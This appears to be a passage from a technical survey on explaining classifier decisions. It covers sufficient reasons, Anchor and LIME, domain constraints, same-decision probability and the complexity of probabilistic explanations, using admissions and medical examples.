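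The high accuracy applies only to formulas short enough to read. In pilot tests, participants were unwilling to work through the two longest forms, one of which lists every situation in full. Booth and colleagues then removed both forms from the study. They think it is usually unreasonable to show people a large formula. The participants were also well educated and rated their familiarity with logic at 3.6 out of 5, so other groups might do worse.

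Lage and colleagues studied which kind of complexity gives people the most trouble. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, and told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and determined each one's food preferences or medical treatment. The invented setting prevented people from relying on what they already knew. Across six experiments, the researchers varied the size of the rule sets, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. The last task resembles using a necessary reason.

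New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both subjects and all three tasks. A circuit saves space by building a shared part once and using it at several gates. If the circuit were printed, that part would become a newly defined concept. A longer formula that repeats a few features may therefore be easier to follow than a compact one with many named parts.

The earlier studies that Lage and colleagues review give mixed results on whether shorter explanations are better. People predicted the outputs of house-price models less accurately when the explanation was longer. In a study of a recommendation system, however, complete explanations were important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. In a study of tools that advise doctors, very detailed explanations increased trust but led doctors to rely on the tool too much, while short ones reduced trust.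 The recommendation-system result casts some doubt on whether showing one sufficient reason is enough when a decision has many.

No published experiment appears to have tested sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations computed from a compiled classifier. The existing studies show that most people can apply a short formula to a given case, but not whether they understand that a decision can stay the same when a sufficient reason for it no longer holds. A direct test would show participants FEG and ask whether an applicant who failed the exam could still get in. The correct answer is yes, because WG is also sufficient, but people may well assume that passing the exam is required. Such gaps are common in research on logical explanations. *STL* (2023), a paper on whether people can use formulas to predict a system's behaviour, says that researchers rarely test whether anyone but themselves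 can interpret the formulas.

### LIME and Anchor

LIME and Anchor can produce shorter explanations because they don't have to cover every case. LIME generates instances close to the one being explained, records the classifier's decisions on them and fits a simpler model to the results. Its explanation describes the simpler model, which may disagree with the classifier. Anchor looks for a part of the instance that makes the same decision highly likely when the other features take random values, whereas a sufficient reason guarantees the decision.

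Darwiche and Hirth regard both tools as approximating sufficient reasons, and the approximation can err in two ways. An optimistic explanation is a proper part of a sufficient reason, so it omits something the guarantee needs. A pessimistic explanation contains a sufficient reason plus unnecessary features, so people have to read more than they need to. For the applicant with every feature positive, W alone would be optimistic and "W, G and E" would be pessimistic.

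The only sufficient reason for the + + + − applicant is WFE, but a tool might return the optimistic explanation WF. According to the classifier's probabilities, 93.4 per cent of applicants with work experience and a first application get in, so WF would count as an anchor if the tool required 90 per cent. WF is one feature shorter than the sufficient reason, but the classifier rejects about one in fifteen of the applicants who match it.

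Those exceptions are the applicants who failed the exam and have poor grades. This applicant also has poor grades, so the classifier would have rejected them if they had failed the exam. The anchor therefore leaves out the feature on which their admission depended. A 6.6 per cent error rate among applicants in general does not mean that the explanation is 93.4 per cent reliable for this applicant.

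The error rate also depends on how the tool fills in the missing features. If all combinations of exam results and grades are equally likely, WF fails for one applicant in four. So an anchor's stated reliability is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution used to calculate it, while a sufficient reason holds under any distribution.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) uses prime implicants as the standard for judging heuristic explanations. With a compiled circuit, it is easy to fix the features in an explanation and test whether they settle the decision. If they do, one drops features for as long as the rest still settle it, which turns "W, G and E" into WG. If they do not, one adds features from the instance until they do, and then drops any that have become unnecessary. For the + + + − applicant, this adds the exam to WF and gives WFE. A fast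 heuristic tool can therefore supply the first guess, while the circuit guarantees that the final explanation is a prime implicant.

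## Shorter explanations from domain constraints and probabilistic guarantees

Sufficient reasons are often long because they must guarantee the decision for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "the patient takes A and not B" gives a reader no more information than "the patient takes A", but a sufficient reason may still have to include both conditions. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, use this example to argue that explanations should only have to hold for possible inputs. Letting the guarantee fail for a small share of inputs can also shorten explanations.

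### Ignoring impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin describe the domain by a constraint, the set of instances that can occur, and treat the classifier as undefined on all others. A term guarantees a class if every possible instance that satisfies the term belongs to that class. A sufficient reason under the constraint is a weakest such term that is true of the instance being explained.

In their example, a company decides which graduates to interview based on whether they took courses in logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). The class formula for an interview is LK ∨ KP ∨ ¬LPA. The university requires every student to take probability or logic. Students can take artificial intelligence only if they take probability, and knowledge representation only if they take artificial intelligence or logic.

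| L K P A | Reasons without the constraint | Reasons under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| − − + + | ¬LPA | ¬LA |
| − + + + | ¬LPA, KP | ¬LA, K |
| + + − − | LK | K |
| + + + + | LK, KP | K |

P disappears from the first reason because everyone who took artificial intelligence also took probability. K is enough by itself because everyone who took K also took logic or probability.

To compute these reasons, one adds all the impossible instances to the class being explained and then applies the usual methods. If κ is the constraint and φ the class formula, the new formula is κ → φ, which can be built in polynomial time when κ and φ are OBDDs with the same feature order. Removing the impossible instances from the class, with the formula κ ∧ φ, would lengthen the reasons instead, because each would also have to imply that the instance is possible.

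Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason under the constraint, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest reason longer. They measured the effect using a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. The tree uses binary features, such as one for each of seven age groups, and the constraint is that each patient belongs to exactly one group. For one patient, the constraint shortened the reason from four literals to three by replacing "not in age group 6 and not in age group 7" with "in age group 1".

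They also compared the shortest reasons for the 5,440 instances that had no reason with one or two literals:

| Literals in the shortest reason | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Under the constraint | 56% | 37% | 7% |

The average falls from about 4.2 literals to 3.5, but these instances make up only 5 per cent of the 109,120 compared. Some of the reduction also comes from undoing the binary encoding. If age were a single feature with seven values, the original reason would already need only one condition on age, "age group 1 to 5".

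Leaving out a constraint makes explanations longer than necessary, but a false constraint can make them wrong. Suppose the university lets an exchange student take knowledge representation without any of the other courses. The company's classifier rejects this student, although K was supposed to guarantee an interview. Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints have no exceptions. That assumption is safe for age groups but less so for course rules, which universities sometimes waive. It is riskier still when constraints are extracted from data, which Ignatiev and colleagues list among recent extensions, because a pattern that holds in every past record may fail in the next one.

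### Reasons that depend on the constraint

Even a correct constraint can produce strange explanations. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise tic-tac-toe boards on which X has won. For a board with X in all three top squares, the constraint that no square holds both marks shortened one reason from six literals to four. Adding the rule that players alternate produced another reason, that the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty and O is in the bottom right corner. This reason guarantees the tree's answer on every board that fits the rules, but it includes none of X's marks.

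*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a reason can name a feature the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier approves a drug for everyone who is not pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, "the patient is a man" is a sufficient reason for approval, although the classifier never uses the patient's sex. An auditor could mistake this for evidence of bias.

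There can also be very many such reasons. In another of their examples, the classifier looks at only one feature, but the constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least about half of the others are true. If there are 21 features and all are true, the decision has one reason that consists of the feature the classifier uses and 184,756 reasons that each consist of ten of the others.

Cooper and Amgoud use the rule described earlier for the adoption agency, which discards a reason if another covers all the same possible instances and more. "Not pregnant" covers all men and some women, so the rule discards "the patient is a man". But the rule can favour longer reasons. For the head injury patient, it discards the three-literal reason, which covers only age group 1, because the four-literal reason covers groups 1 to 5. It also makes finding a reason computationally harder. Checking only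 a sample of instances makes this much easier, but the explanations for different decisions may then be inconsistent with one another.

### The same-decision probability

A constraint either allows an instance or rules it out, whereas a probability distribution can give unlikely instances less weight. For an instance x and a part z of it, the same-decision probability is the chance that a random instance containing z gets the same decision as x:

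SDP(z) = Pr(f(X) = f(x) | z).

Darwiche and Choi introduced the same-decision probability in 2010 to measure how much confidence a decision deserves when it rests on noisy sensor readings and a probability threshold. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, use it to decide whether to gather more information before acting. It differs from the probability that the classifier compares with the threshold. In one of their examples, an intrusion alarm has read two of its four sensors and reports an intrusion if the probability is at least 0.5. With one set of sensor error rates, the probability of an intrusion is 0.775, but there is a 22 per cent chance that the other two readings would reverse the decision. With another set, the probability is only 0.599, but the other two readings could not reverse the decision. Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision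 Probability*, applied the measure to explaining Bayesian network classifiers.

A δ-sufficient reason is a part of the instance whose same-decision probability is at least δ. It is minimal if no smaller part of it reaches δ. When δ = 1, the minimal δ-sufficient reasons are the ordinary sufficient reasons if every instance has positive probability, and the sufficient reasons under Gorji and Rubin's constraint if impossible instances have probability zero.

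For the university applicant with all four features positive, knowing only that the applicant has good grades (G) leaves eight possible instances. The classifier admits the four with work experience (W) and the one without it who is a first-time applicant (F) and passed the exam (E). If all eight are equally likely, the same-decision probability is 5/8, or 0.625. The last column below instead uses the distribution of applicants defined by the naive Bayes network.

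| Known features | SDP, all instances equally likely | SDP, network's own distribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| G | 0.625 | 0.795 |
| W | 0.625 | 0.814 |
| F and E | 0.75 | 0.839 |
| W and F | 0.75 | 0.934 |
| W and G | 1 | 1 |

The choice of distribution can change the explanation. With δ = 0.8, the shortest reason is W under the network's distribution, but WG if all instances are equally likely.

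### Why minimal reasons become harder to find

Dropping features one at a time finds an ordinary sufficient reason because a set of features that guarantees the decision still guarantees it when another feature is added. When δ is below 1, however, adding a feature can lower the probability of the decision.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a decision tree over three binary features that outputs yes unless exactly two of them are positive. Take the instance with all three positive. With no features known, the probability of a yes is 5/8, because five of the eight instances get a yes. Knowing any one or two of the instance's features lowers the probability to 1/2, and knowing all three raises it to 1. If the threshold δ is 5/8, dropping any single feature from the full instance takes the probability below the threshold,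 so the usual procedure stops with all three, even though dropping all three at once would meet the threshold.

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ. An ordinary sufficient reason, by contrast, is easy to find on a tree. Finding a shortest δ-sufficient reason is hard for every fixed δ, including 1. The hard part is choosing which features to keep, since the probability for a given choice is easy to compute by counting instances on the tree.

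Two restrictions make finding a shortest reason tractable. One limits how many features any subtree shares with the rest of the tree. If this number never exceeds a fixed constant, an algorithm can process the subtrees almost independently and combine their results to find a shortest reason in polynomial time.

The other is monotonicity, which means that each feature value either always helps the decision or always hurts it. Dropping a value that hurts never lowers the probability, and dropping one that helps never raises it, so dropping features one at a time again leads to a minimal reason. This also works on monotone OBDDs, including the compiled admissions classifier. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether a shortest reason is easy to find for monotone trees. For trees outside these classes, they encode the problem for a SAT solver, including the additions needed to count instances.

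For weighted sums, by contrast, choosing the features is easy when all instances are equally likely. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows that it is enough to rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and keep the top ones. But computing the probability exactly is #P-hard, so the method estimates it from random instances and uses binary search to find how many features to keep.

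An estimate can be misleading if the true probability is very close to the required probability δ. The algorithm therefore replaces δ with a random value within a chosen distance ε of it and returns a shortest reason for that value. It runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. With 500 features, an ε of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it needs more than 100 million random instances at each step of the search.

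Explanations can become much shorter. One of their examples has 1,000 binary features, with a weight of 1,000 for the first and 1 for each of the others, and a threshold of 1,250. If every feature is positive, a sufficient reason must include the first feature and 250 others. The first feature alone preserves the decision with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the others will be positive.

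This probability depends on treating all instances as equally likely. If each of the other features were positive only 20 per cent of the time, about 200 of them would be positive on average. The first feature alone would then preserve the decision in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. A sufficient reason with 251 features would hold under either distribution.

### Learning the distribution from data

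Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, learn the distribution from data and represent it as a probabilistic circuit. Computing the same-decision probability exactly remains hard (NP-hard when the classifier and the distribution are both naive Bayes), so they use the expected prediction EP(z), the classifier's output averaged over the unknown features. A suitable probabilistic circuit makes this average efficient to compute for forests that sum the scores of their decision trees.

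The expected prediction also gives a lower bound on the same-decision probability. If T is the decision threshold and U is the highest output the classifier can give once z is fixed, then for a positive decision

SDP(z) > (EP(z) − T) / (U − T).

For the admissions applicant, let z be W and F. The expected prediction under the network's distribution is 0.935, the highest possible output is 0.997, and the threshold is 0.5. The bound is therefore (0.935 − 0.5)/(0.997 − 0.5), or about 0.875, while the true value is 0.934.

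Their method looks for the explanation with the highest expected prediction among those with at most k features. It builds explanations one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each size, so it may miss the best one. They tested it on census data with 11 features, where an exhaustive search could find the shortest ordinary sufficient reasons.

| Method | Average number of features | Average SDP |
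|---|---|---|
| Shortest sufficient reason | 4.30 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, one feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, two features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, three features | 2.99 | 0.98 |
| Anchor | 2.02 | 0.98 |

Accepting a 5 per cent average failure rate more than halves the length of the explanations. Some explanations are weaker than the averages suggest, since the standard deviation is 0.08 with two features and 0.19 with one. Anchor did at least as well on these data.

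The results were different for images of the digits 3 and 5. Anchor's explanations were meant to be 95 per cent reliable, but preserved the decision in only 66 per cent of samples from the learned distribution. Wang and colleagues reached 86 per cent with the same number of pixels and 99 per cent with ten. This comparison favours their method, which optimises for the distribution used in the test. A learned distribution may also differ from the people or images the classifier will encounter, and the same-decision probability does not account for this difference.

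### Averaging over all decisions

Bassan and colleagues found in 2026 that the problem becomes easier if one explains the classifier as a whole. They look for one set of features whose values preserve the decision with an average probability of at least δ over all instances. Adding a feature to this set can never lower that average probability.

In the admissions classifier, if all instances are equally likely, the average rises from 0.53 with no features known to 0.66 with G and 0.81 with W and G. For the − + + + applicant, however, adding the lack of work experience to G lowers the probability of admission from 0.625 to 0.25.

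Dropping features one at a time therefore finds a minimal set for the whole classifier. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if a fixed data set supplies the distribution. Even with a fixed data set, explaining single decisions of neural networks and tree ensembles remains NP-hard. These results help an engineer who wants to know which features matter overall, but a rejected applicant still needs an explanation of their own case.

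### When a small chance of failure matters

Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that a bank customer would hardly care whether an explanation holds for 95 per cent of similar applicants or for 94.9997 per cent, but would notice if it were much longer. A bank that has promised 95 per cent can set the target δ slightly higher to allow for the algorithm's error. However, they prove that even a small increase in δ can require many more features, so it is worth computing explanations for several values of δ before choosing one.

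A probabilistic reason is an adequate summary of what usually happens to similar applicants, but, like the anchor WF, it is a poor basis for advice about which features a person can safely change.

A probabilistic guarantee can also hide bias, as in the decision to admit Scott. The classifier admits anyone with his work experience, passed exam and good grades (WEG) who is a first-time applicant or comes from a rich hometown. That covers three of the four combinations of the remaining two features, so WEG is a δ-sufficient reason for δ = 0.75 if all instances are equally likely. WEG contains no protected feature, yet the decision is biased because Scott is a repeat applicant whom the classifier would reject if his hometown weren't rich. A test for biased decisions therefore needs reasons that hold for every instance.
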